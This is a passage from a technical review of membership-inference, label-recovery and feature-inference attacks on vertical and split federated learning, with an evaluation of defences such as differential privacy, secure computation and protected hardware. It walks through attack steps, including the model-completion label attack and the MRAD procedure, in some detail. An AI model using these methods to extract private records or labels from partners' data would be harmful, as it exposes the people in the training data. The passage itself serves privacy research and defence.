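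The shop may not need shadow models, because it knows which shared customers were in the training set and can train an attack model on the target's outputs for members and non-members. But with that knowledge it has little reason to attack, except to check a deletion or to study what an outsider could learn.

If the matching protocol hides the overlap, the shop loses those known examples and shadow systems become useful again. The shadow systems would also have to reproduce the protocol's filler records, because the shop would be trying to tell real bank records from filler.

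The shop might try to recover the bank columns it lacks. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker who controls the trained vertical model and sees its predictions can infer other parties' features without background information about how the data are distributed. For neural networks and random forests, the method uses predictions accumulated over many records. However, an ordinary active party has only part of the model, and columns recovered with errors would make poorer shadow training data than real ones.

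### How the bank can recover labels

The bank receives the gradient of the shop's loss with respect to the bank's outputs, and the size of that gradient is a rough indication of how well the model fits a record. The bank can't compute the loss itself because it has neither the labels nor the top model, but Fu and colleagues found that it can infer many of the labels using its own bottom model.

Training pushes the bank's bottom model to produce outputs that help the top model predict the label. After training, the bank can exploit this through what Fu and colleagues call model completion:

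1. Add new, randomly initialised layers to the trained bottom model, ending in one output per class.
2. Get the true labels of a few dozen people. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its own employees.
3. Train the completed model on those labelled records together with unlabelled ones, for which the training method uses the model's own guesses as provisional labels.
4. Run any customer's bank columns through the completed model to predict the label.

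The bank follows the training protocol throughout, so the shop sees nothing unusual. In the main image tests, two parties each had half of every picture. The table compares the share of CIFAR-10 labels that the attacker recovered with the trained bottom model and with one of the same design that started from random parameters.

| Known labels | Trained bottom model, training pictures | Trained bottom model, new pictures | Random start, training pictures | Random start, new pictures |
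|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 52.4% | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 63.9% | 32.9% | 32.2% |

With one labelled picture for each of ten classes, the attack recovered about two thirds of the training labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Nearly all of that success came from the vertical training. On a medical dataset of breast-tissue images, the attack used 70 labels and reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.76.

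The bank can recover slightly more labels by tampering with training. Fu and colleagues built an optimiser that makes the attacker's bottom model change faster, so that the top model relies on it more. With 40 known labels, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 training labels recovered from 80.2% to 84.8%, and lowered the joint model's test accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

In vertical systems that add up the parties' outputs without a top model, the signs of the gradient reveal the true class, as they can in a U-shaped split. Fu and colleagues used these signs to recover every training label on all six datasets.

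The bank could use the recovered labels to train shadow models on its own columns, though about one in five of those labels would be wrong in the 40-label test. Because these models would imitate a network that uses only bank data, they would not reproduce how the real top model combines both firms' outputs. The bank would still need the shop's columns for that.

### Membership traces in the bottom model

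Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a bottom model can reveal membership, although they did not test for it. With 40 known labels, the completed CIFAR-10 model was 17 percentage points more accurate on training pictures than on new ones. The crude rule from the background section, which counts a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly, would therefore have an advantage of 0.17 and be right about 59% of the time.

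The completion step could account for part of the gap if its unlabelled pictures were also training pictures. But the models that started from random parameters went through the same step and had a gap of less than one point. This supports vertical training as the main cause, although those models had learned so little that they might not have shown a gap anyway.

The gap varied greatly between datasets.

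| Data | Known labels | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 17.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 17.7 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | −0.4 |
| Criteo (online advertising) | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 0.4 |

Criteo is the closest of these datasets to a commercial partnership between a bank and a shop. The crude rule would barely beat guessing on it, though a calibrated attack might do better.

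A bank in a vertical federated network already knows who was in the training set. Membership leakage from its bottom model matters if someone steals or buys that model without the customer list. The new holder could train the missing top model on a few labeled examples, then test whether a given person was in the training set using only that person's bank columns and label.

### Filling in the missing columns

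Wang and colleagues designed their partial-feature attack, MRAD, for an attacker who knows some of Alice's columns and has the whole model. It relies on the loss valleys around training records. If the known columns belong to a member, adjusting the unknown ones to lower the loss should lead towards a realistic record. If they don't, the search is more likely to end at an unrealistic one.

1. Set the unknown columns to zero and join them to the known ones.
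2. Keep the known columns fixed and adjust the unknown ones to lower the model's loss for a label $y$ that fits the known columns:

$$\min_{x_{\text{unknown}}} L\big(f(x_{\text{known}}, x_{\text{unknown}}),\, y\big)$$

3. Measure the distance $d$ from the completed record to the average of complete auxiliary records in class $y$.
4. Compare $d$ with the median distance $m$ for real records in that class, using the typical deviation $s$ from that median as the unit:

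$$\delta = \frac{|d - m|}{s}$$

5. Repeat the procedure with a shadow model, starting from the same known columns.
6. Divide the shadow model's $\delta$ by the target's. A high result suggests membership.

Suppose real records in Alice's class have a median distance of 10 and a typical deviation of 2. The target model's completed version of her record has a distance of 11, so its $\delta$ is 0.5. The shadow model's version has a distance of 16, so its $\delta$ is 3. The score is 6 because the target model used Alice's known columns to produce a much more realistic record than the shadow model did, which had never trained on her data.

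Wang and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.6 with 40% of the features missing, both on STL-10, a collection of colour photographs, and on Epsilon, a table of simulated physics data. The attack began to work when about half of the features were known. It weakened when 90% were known, because so few values were left to fill in that completed records looked realistic for both members and non-members. The attack failed when the researchers used random values instead of step 2.

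An AUC of 0.6 would be weak evidence that any particular person was a member. Even with 80% of the features known and the tests' main settings, four versions of the attack identified only 26% to 32% of STL-10 members at a 10% false-positive rate. If 1% of the people tested were members, about 97% of those flagged at these rates would not be members.

One experiment used a table of diabetes patients with ten columns, of which the attacker knew only race, age and gender. The attack's AUC was between 0.58 and 0.65. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an attack could reveal that Alice has diabetes, but they tested whether anyone with that combination of values was in the training set, and they left out non-members who share a combination with a member. Many people have Alice's race, age and gender, so a correct answer about the combination may not reveal whether she was in the training set.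 This objection would carry less weight if the attacker were a bank with dozens of columns, because those would identify her much more precisely.

Wang and colleagues tested undivided networks and hid features at random, so most missing pixels still had known neighbours. In a vertical network, one firm's columns are missing as a block, so the results may not apply.

The white-box assumption is a bigger obstacle. To adjust the shop's columns, the bank would need gradients that pass through the top model and the shop's bottom model, and it has neither model. The shop likewise lacks the bank's bottom model. An attacker would have to obtain a copy of the whole network or build a substitute for the missing parts.

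The shop could try a variant that doesn't use the bank's bottom model. It could search directly for the bank output, rather than the bank's columns, that gives the lowest loss for Alice when combined with the shop's own columns, then check whether that output resembles the real ones it received during training. This might be useful in a system that hides the overlap, as long as the shop still sees individual outputs, but it would need testing.

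### What the surveys report

Surveys of privacy in vertical federated learning contain little on membership inference. Yu, Han and colleagues classify attacks by whether they recover features, labels or parts of the model, and they leave out membership because the parties match their records. They also say that privacy research on vertical federated learning lags far behind research on horizontal federated learning.

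*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) says that vertical systems are vulnerable to membership inference. Its only sentence on the subject credits Li and colleagues with an attack by one party in a two-party system trained to predict a yes-or-no label. The cited paper is *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, which, as its title indicates, is about recovering labels. The survey therefore appears to have misclassified a label attack as membership inference, and the citation is not good evidence that anyone had demonstrated a membership attack on a vertical network.

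Research on deletion provides more direct measurements. It aims to remove records from a trained network without retraining from scratch, and some researchers use membership attacks to check whether the removal worked.

### A deletion check on divided images

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification*, cut images in half and gave the left halves to one party and the right halves to another. Their system is also partly horizontal, because it averages models across five or ten clients. They then removed one client's contribution from the party with the right halves by training the model to raise its loss on that client's data, and then running a few rounds of normal training.

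To check the result, they trained shadow models and a separate attack model for each class, much as Shokri and colleagues had done. The table gives the attack's recall, which is the share of the removed client's records that the attack labelled as members.

| Data | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
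| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.992 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.937 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are not decisive because Han and colleagues give no false-positive rate. An attack that labels every record a member has a recall of 1. On handwritten digits, Yeom and colleagues' loss-threshold attack had a recall close to 1 but did barely better than guessing.

The zeros are also surprising because a digit classifier is usually confident about new digits too, so one would expect an attack that finds 99% of members to mislabel many non-members. The removed records are non-members after retraining, yet the attack labeled none of them as members.

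The test data may explain this. Han and colleagues added a small pattern to up to 80% of the target client's images and labelled them as a chosen class, to see whether the model would forget the pattern. A model that never saw the pattern would usually give those images a different class, which makes them easy to recognise as non-members. If the membership test used the altered images, it measured whether the model had forgotten the pattern, which is much easier to detect than whether it had forgotten an ordinary record.

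### A deletion check on single records

Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying the Right to be Forgotten*, tested a system with one active and two passive parties. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they deleted half of the images in two of the ten classes, which made up 10% of the training set. Their method, FedORA, makes the model less certain about the deleted images while keeping its loss low on the rest.

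They trained an attack model on outputs from the original network itself, for both members and non-members. After deletion, they used it to test whether the deleted pictures still looked like members. They describe this check as using a shadow model, but no model had to imitate the target. A success rate of 0.5 means the attack could not tell deleted pictures from unseen ones.

| Network tested | Attack success rate |
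|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted pictures | 0.52 |
| After deletion with FedORA | 0.53 |
| After deletion with three other methods | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| After FedORA without the part that causes forgetting | 0.84 |

The last row is the most relevant to membership inference. Without the part that causes forgetting, the network still classified 86% of the supposedly deleted pictures correctly, so it had clearly kept what it learned from them. An attack model with access to the outputs could recognise these pictures quite well. This is fairly direct evidence that a vertical network can leak membership through its predictions.

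An outsider could not achieve the 0.84 success rate, because the attack model learned from the target's real members. The success rate also doesn't show how many members the attack would find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a separate test, Jiang and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, planted altered images among the records to be deleted. If the membership test included these images, 0.84 would overstate the risk to ordinary records.

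In another test, Jiang and colleagues deleted a single picture and the attack's success rate was exactly 0.5, which they interpret as confirming that the picture's influence was gone. If the attack compared the deleted picture with one unseen picture, 0.5 means only that it got one of the two right. One such result can't confirm anything about Alice's record.

An unlearning method can also remove too much. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network still classified more than 59% of the deleted pictures correctly, because it had learned their classes from other pictures. After FedORA, the figure was below 35%. Jiang and colleagues count the lower figure as more effective forgetting, but an attacker who sees that a network is unusually uncertain about Alice can infer that her record was probably deleted, and so was once in the training set. Their attack model would not necessarily detect this, because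 it tested for signs of membership.

### Looking past the predictions

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* that checks based on a network's predictions can miss what remains in its inner layers. This matters in a vertical federated network because the passive parties send their intermediate outputs to the active party.

Researchers used seven methods to delete a whole class from networks trained on seven datasets. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the outputs of its second-to-last layer to predict whether a record belonged to the deleted class.

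On chest X-rays that included COVID-19 cases, a method called Boundary Unlearning reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero, so it passed the usual check. The probe still recognised that class with 94.7% accuracy, about 15 points higher than the 79.2% reached by a probe on a network retrained without the class. A probe can recognise a class that the network never saw because the network can still learn features that distinguish it. Running Boundary Unlearning for longer did not remove the excess on this dataset, and made the network worse at everything else.

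The probe detects whether a network retains information about a class, which is different from detecting whether one person's record was in the training set. Yu, Zeng and colleagues also deleted a random 5% or 10% of the training records and tested whether the probe could identify them. Its accuracy was close to 50% for every method and for the retrained network.

That doesn't prove the methods worked. Simple fine-tuning on the remaining data, which changed the network very little in the class experiments, also scored about 50%, so the probe probably couldn't detect single records in the first place. Akter and colleagues similarly found almost nothing when they applied logistic regression to cut-layer outputs, and neither test used each record's loss. Jiang and colleagues achieved a success rate of 0.84 using predictions, which suggests that predictions can reveal more about a single record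 than the inner layers can.

An auditor could get a better answer by adapting LiRA. The auditor would retrain the network many times without Alice's record and convert each network's confidence in her true class to LiRA's scale. Suppose those values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A successful deletion should then produce a value near 3. If the audited network gives 5.5, it probably still retains information about her record. If it gives 0, the deletion probably removed too much.

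Checking every deletion request this way would take a lot of work, because both firms must take part in each retraining. A single retraining without Alice would already delete her record. The check makes more sense as a test of a deletion method, run on a sample of people before the firms rely on that method for everyone else.

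## Defences and what they cost

A defence can change how the network trains, what the parties send each other, or who can inspect the result, and each stops different attackers. For example, hiding the cut-layer outputs from a server does not stop an outsider who buys predictions from the finished model.

### Less overfitting

The simplest defence is to stop the network from fitting its training records too closely. Fan and colleagues tried this in P3SL with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. In its usual form, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ and penalty $\lambda$ becomes

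$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla L$$

Every parameter shrinks a little at each training step unless the gradient from the data counteracts it. A parameter that only helps to memorise one picture gets that gradient from one picture, so it tends to shrink more than a parameter that helps with thousands.

With $\lambda = 0.08$, the shadow attack did no better than random guessing, even when the shadow and target models had trained for the same number of epochs.

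| Epochs | Attack accuracy without penalty | Attack accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Fan and colleagues don't report how accurately the penalised network classified pictures, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. It could be large, because image classifiers commonly use penalties below 0.001. At P3SL's learning rate of 0.01, the penalty shrinks each parameter by 0.08% per step. If the clients shared all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in batches of 256, one pass would take about 196 steps and shrink a parameter that the training data didn't reinforce by about 15%. A network penalised this heavily may learn little, and would then have little information to leak about its training pictures.

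The attack may also have failed because the shadow model was trained differently from the target, rather than because the penalty protected privacy. The attack had already done no better than guessing when the shadow model trained for 20 epochs more or fewer than the target. Fan and colleagues don't say whether they used the penalty on the shadow model too. If they used it only on the target, that mismatch alone might explain the result. A real server could avoid the mismatch, since it chooses the training settings in P3SL.

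They did not try a calibrated attack such as LiRA. An accuracy of 0.51 is consistent with an attack that identifies 2% of members with no false positives, and a different attack could do better against the same network. Song and Mittal had already bypassed two defences that looked about this strong. LiRA has also worked against networks trained with standard measures against overfitting, though combining several of these measures weakens it.

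If the penalised network stayed accurate, LiRA would probably still identify some of the more unusual pictures as members. To find out, researchers would have to train LiRA's shadow models with the same penalty and report both the network's accuracy and the share of members found.

### Clipping and noise at the cut

Akter and colleagues left the training objective alone and altered the 32 numbers that each client sends per patient. The client first shortens any output vector $z$ longer than 1, then adds a little random noise to each number:

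$$z \leftarrow z \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert z \rVert}\right), \qquad z \leftarrow z + 0.05\,n, \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noise vector has a typical length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 0.28$, a little over a quarter of the longest output that clipping allows.

They tested this defence in the hybrid mode, where the server also averages the clients' layers. In the table, "before" means without the defence and "after" means with it.

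| Data | Rounds, before | Rounds, after | Task AUC, before | Task AUC, after | Audit AUC, before | Audit AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 4 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| MEPS | 10 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| NHANES | 6 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that the defence can reduce the audited leakage with a modest loss of accuracy. The figures don't support the claim of reduced leakage, because the audit had found no leakage to reduce. On eICU, the attack's score fell from 0.48 to 0.42, most likely by chance. This is not an improvement, because an attacker who reversed every prediction would score 0.58, which is further from guessing than the original 0.48.

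The defence's effect on accuracy is hard to determine. On MEPS the task AUC fell by 8 points, but the defended network also trained for 4 rounds instead of 10. Two undefended networks that trained for 4 rounds, one split and one horizontal, scored 0.62 and 0.66, so the shorter training could account for the whole drop. On NHANES the defended network trained for more rounds. Its overall score didn't change, but the average of the clients' separate scores fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

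Noise that protects against one attack may do little against another. P3SL clients also add noise at the cut, and Fan and colleagues set its strength so that a server can't reconstruct recognisable pictures. A client with the shallowest cut used a noise scale of 2.15, while clients with the deepest cut used only 0.02 because reconstruction was already difficult there. But Fan and colleagues' membership attack was about equally accurate at every cut, so such weak noise would give clients with deep cuts almost no extra protection against it.

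The clinical defence has no formal guarantee, so Akter and colleagues call it an engineering control. They did not derive the amount of noise from any stated limit on leakage. The server also receives a new noisy output for the same patient in every round. If the client's layers change little between rounds, averaging ten of these outputs cuts the noise to about a third. The labels and the client's layers, which the server collects for averaging, are unprotected.

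### Differential privacy

Differential privacy starts from the limit and works back to the noise. Take two training sets that are identical except that $D$ contains Alice's record and $D'$ does not. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

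and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the procedure would produce much the same models with or without Alice. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, often $10^{-5}$. Anything that an attacker computes from the trained model inherits the guarantee, whatever the attacker's skill, data or number of shadow models.

The standard way to train a network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martin Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

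1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
3. Scale down any gradient longer than a fixed length $\gamma$.
4. Add up the batch's gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\gamma$ to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide by the batch size $B$ and update the model.
7. Keep a running total of the privacy cost, and stop when it reaches the chosen $\varepsilon$.

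Steps 3 to 6 give the gradient that the model learns from:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{g_j}{\max(1, \lVert g_j \rVert / \gamma)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2\gamma^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose the clipping threshold $\gamma$ is 1.2 and Bob's unusual record produces a gradient of length 6. Clipping divides the gradient by 5, so Bob's record can't move the sum by more than 1.2, and the noise hides a shift of that size. One drawback is that the model also learns less from Bob's record, because clipping weakens unusual records most.

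Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, give a standard rule for how much noise is enough when $\varepsilon$ is small:

$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the records in each batch, $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise, and so does training for four times as many steps.

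### The limit on an attack

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker to call Alice a member. The probability of landing in $S$ when she was in the training set is the attack's true-positive rate for her, and the probability when she wasn't is its false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

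$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Exchanging the two datasets, and using the models that lead to a verdict of non-member, gives a second limit:

$$\text{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \text{FPR} - \delta)$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first limit works out as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible true-positive rate, plus $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
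| 2 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

The first limit has no effect once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 6.9. The second still applies at $\varepsilon = 8$, but it only rules out true-positive rates above 99.97%.

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the protection is strong. If 1% of the people an attacker asks about are members, at most about 2.7% of its accusations can be correct, ignoring $\delta$. The limit holds for Alice's own record, not just on average over many people, so an unusual medical history doesn't weaken it.

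### The NIST genomics test

A large $\varepsilon$ can make attacks harder in practice, even when the mathematical bound guarantees no protection. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) reports results from a red-team event that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2025. The data were split horizontally, so each of the four clients held whole records of different soybean plants, with 125,767 gene variants per plant. The clients trained networks to predict the colour of the seed coat.

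The attacker was the central server, which could query each client's complete model and colluded with one client whose members it knew. It had at most 95 possible members for any client, too few to train reliable shadow models. De Carvalho Bertoli instead trained seven attack classifiers on the models' outputs, then combined their scores with the loss in a final classifier.

Attackers in the event had to assign each of 73 plants to the right client or to none, where guessing is right about 26% of the time. A separate test on the colluding client's 13 members and 103 non-members allowed one false positive, a rate of just under 1%. For comparison, de Carvalho Bertoli ran a simplified LiRA that uses only the loss and no shadow models. The last column comes from a separate simulation of federated training, where guessing is right about 25% of the time.

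| Privacy setting | Plants assigned correctly | Members found, combined attack | Members found, simplified LiRA | Accuracy at predicting seed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | About 93% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 38.4% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 80% to 85% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 24.7% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16% to 47% |

With $\varepsilon = 200$, the simplified LiRA went from finding nearly every member to finding none, but the combined attack still found four members. Anyone who tested the defence with only the simplified LiRA would have concluded that it protected every member.

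The result for $\varepsilon = 10$ is weak evidence that the defence works. Finding none of 13 members is consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%, and networks trained with that much noise had barely learned the task. The private networks also used a different optimiser, and a different form of normalisation because the usual one mixes information between the records in a batch, so noise isn't the only difference between the first row and the others.

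The experiment is better evidence about how to test a defence than about which $\varepsilon$ a split or vertical network needs. Its data have many features and few records, which makes the attack easier and increases the effect of the noise. Its server also had advantages that a split-learning server or a vertical partner lacks.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee protects whatever differs between $D$ and $D'$, so someone has to define that difference. For horizontal federated learning, Tran and colleagues distinguish sample-level privacy, which hides a single record, from client-level privacy, which hides everything one client contributed. The vertical case has more options because Alice's record consists of some columns at the bank, others at the shop, and a label.

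| Difference between $D$ and $D'$ | What the guarantee hides |
|---|---|
| Alice's whole row, including the label | Whether she was in the training set |
| The bank's columns for Alice | What the bank knew about her |
| All of the bank's columns | Everything the bank contributed |

Only the first choice addresses membership inference. The third would need so much noise that the bank's data would probably be useless to the model.

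If each firm protects only what it releases about its own columns, their privacy budgets add together. With $\varepsilon = 1$ at each firm, the combined columns have $\varepsilon = 2$, and the largest possible true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to 0.74%. The label needs protection too, or the whole row has no guarantee. The guarantee also weakens when one person has several rows. If Alice has three hospital stays in the data, $\varepsilon = 1$ per row becomes $\varepsilon = 3$ for her, which allows a true-positive rate of about 2%, plus a larger $\delta$ term.

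None of these defences hides the customer match, which the partners made before training. The match also complicates DP-SGD, which needs less noise when nobody knows which records are in a batch. In vertical training, the parties have to process the same customers at the same time. Jin and colleagues point out that all parties know the order of the records after matching, so they can't simply agree on a secret random batch.

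### Secure computation

Cryptography can hide the batches and everything else the parties exchange. In secure multiparty computation, several servers calculate with numbers that none of them can see. To hide the number 7, a client splits it into three shares that add up to 7, such as 15, −20 and 12, and gives one to each of three servers. Real systems draw the shares at random in modular arithmetic, so that a share reveals nothing by itself. The servers can add two hidden numbers by each adding the shares they hold, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages, which makes training slow.

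Secure training keeps cut-layer outputs, gradients and labels from the servers, but it does not change the finished model. If ordinary training would make the model unusually confident about one person's record, secure training will too, and an outsider can still detect that confidence. Jin and colleagues make this objection to earlier encrypted systems for vertical federated learning.

Their own protocol, developed at Visa Research and published in 2026, adds differentially private noise inside the secure computation. In their tests, two clients held different parts of every picture, and three servers trained the top model:

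1. Each client runs its data once through its bottom model, which is already trained on public pictures and stays frozen.
2. The clients split the outputs and labels into shares and send them to the servers.
3. Before each pass over the data, the servers shuffle the hidden rows so that nobody knows which record is in which batch.
4. The servers compute and clip each record's gradient and add up the batch, all in shares.
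5. They add noise that they generated together, so that no server knows it, and update the top model.
6. At the end they reveal only the trained top model.

Each clipped gradient depends on both clients' outputs and on the label, so the limit covers everything Alice's row contributes to the top model. The hidden values stay secret only if the servers follow the protocol and do not collude, since any two of the three could recover them.

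A second version skips the shuffle and correlates the noise between steps so that some of it cancels out during training. A third version also updates parts of the bottom models, using gradients that each client estimates from the noisy totals.

### Accuracy and cost of the Visa protocol

The table shows test accuracy for the shuffling version after 20 passes over the data. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are the public datasets used to pretrain the bottom models, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters.

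| $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10, from ImageNet | CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100 | EMNIST, from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 73.8% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 69.4% | 81.2% | 74.0% |

Going from no protection to $\varepsilon = 10$ lowers performance by 10 to 16 points, but tightening from 10 to 1 lowers it by at most about 5 more. The first drop is probably due mainly to freezing the bottom models, which the unprotected system trained, rather than to noise. Firms that can accept that initial loss have little reason to stop at $\varepsilon = 8$, where the formal limit is useless, because going to $\varepsilon = 1$ adds so little further loss.

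Jin and colleagues also tested having clients add calibrated noise to their own outputs, the formal version of the clinical study's defence. After 100 passes over CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.3% at $\varepsilon = 1$, about the same as guessing, and 24.0% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The shuffling protocol reached 63.7% and 72.9% at the same two settings.

A standard formula for Gaussian noise shows why. If changing one record can move a released vector by at most $\Delta$, a single release needs

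$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Two vectors clipped to length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7. That is nearly 200 times the noise in the clinical study, and it covers only one round. The secure protocol can use far less noise because it adds it once, to the sum for a batch of 128 records.

Jin and colleagues ran a membership attack on CIFAR-10 models trained for 100 passes. Its AUC was 0.68 against the unprotected system and 0.51 or 0.52 against the protected ones at $\varepsilon = 8$. The attack sets its threshold using population data rather than shadow models, so it may miss members that LiRA would find, as the simplified attack did in the genomics test. Part of the drop in AUC may also come from freezing the bottom models, which then can't memorise any private images. A run with frozen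 bottom models and no noise would show how much protection the noise adds.

The defence requires considerable computation for such a small top model, which is a single layer with about 20,000 weights in the ImageNet version. On a fast local network, the shuffling version took 14.9 seconds and 474 megabytes of traffic per batch. The reported timings imply about 313 batches per pass, so 20 passes would take about 26 hours and 3 terabytes of traffic. On a slower network between distant sites, the same 20 passes would take about six days.

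Updating the bottom models as well raises the training time to nearly ten days on the local network and about fifty on the slower one. In the ImageNet tests on CIFAR-10, updating them improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 points over the version with correlated noise and frozen bottom models. All these timings come from one laptop with simulated network delays and exclude the preparatory work that the servers do before training.

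### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the device's operating system can't read. A company could use one to put a model on customers' phones without exposing the model's parameters. Customers would then have black-box access instead of white-box access.

Several earlier designs protect only some of a network's layers, because the protected memory was small. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) found that attackers can combine the exposed layers with public data and public models to extract private information. Citing this finding, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, place the whole model inside a protected virtual machine, using a newer design from the chip company Arm. A split-learning server also holds some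 of a network's layers, so it could try an attack similar to the one Zhang and colleagues describe.

They ran a shadow-model attack with and without this protection. The black-box attacker saw only the predicted class, while the white-box attacker also used the loss and gradients. The table gives the attack's success rate when the attacker's shadow dataset was as large as the training set. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

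| Model and access | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, exposed | 71.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| AlexNet, protected | 68.9% | 76.0% | 69.0% |
| ResNet18, exposed | 70.0% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| ResNet18, protected | 68.9% | 85.8% | 81.4% |

Abdollahi and colleagues report an average fall of 8.3 percentage points across these and twelve further comparisons with smaller shadow datasets. Their individual results average 8.6 points; the reported average is lower because they understate the ResNet18 figure. Much of the average fall comes from two comparisons against the protected AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where the attack scored exactly 50.0% with both of the smaller shadow datasets, compared with 76.0% with the full one.

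An attacker who sees only the predicted class can always guess, without shadow data, that every correctly classified record is a member. The attack classifier therefore probably failed to train in those two cases. Without them, the average drop is 5.9 points. Even with the hardware in place, the attacks in the table succeeded 69% to 86% of the time, because the predictions themselves reveal membership.

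Abdollahi and colleagues found that the protected machine executed 17% to 22% more instructions per prediction than an ordinary virtual machine. They measured this in a simulator, which can't give reliable timings, because no compatible chips existed yet. They also assume that the attacker doesn't tamper with the chip or infer secrets from side effects such as its memory traffic.

They tested only undivided networks. In a split network, protected hardware could keep the server's operator from reading the later layers or the clients' outputs. If the hardware also did not return gradients, the operator couldn't train a stand-in client in the usual way. An outsider who pays for predictions would still receive the same predictions.
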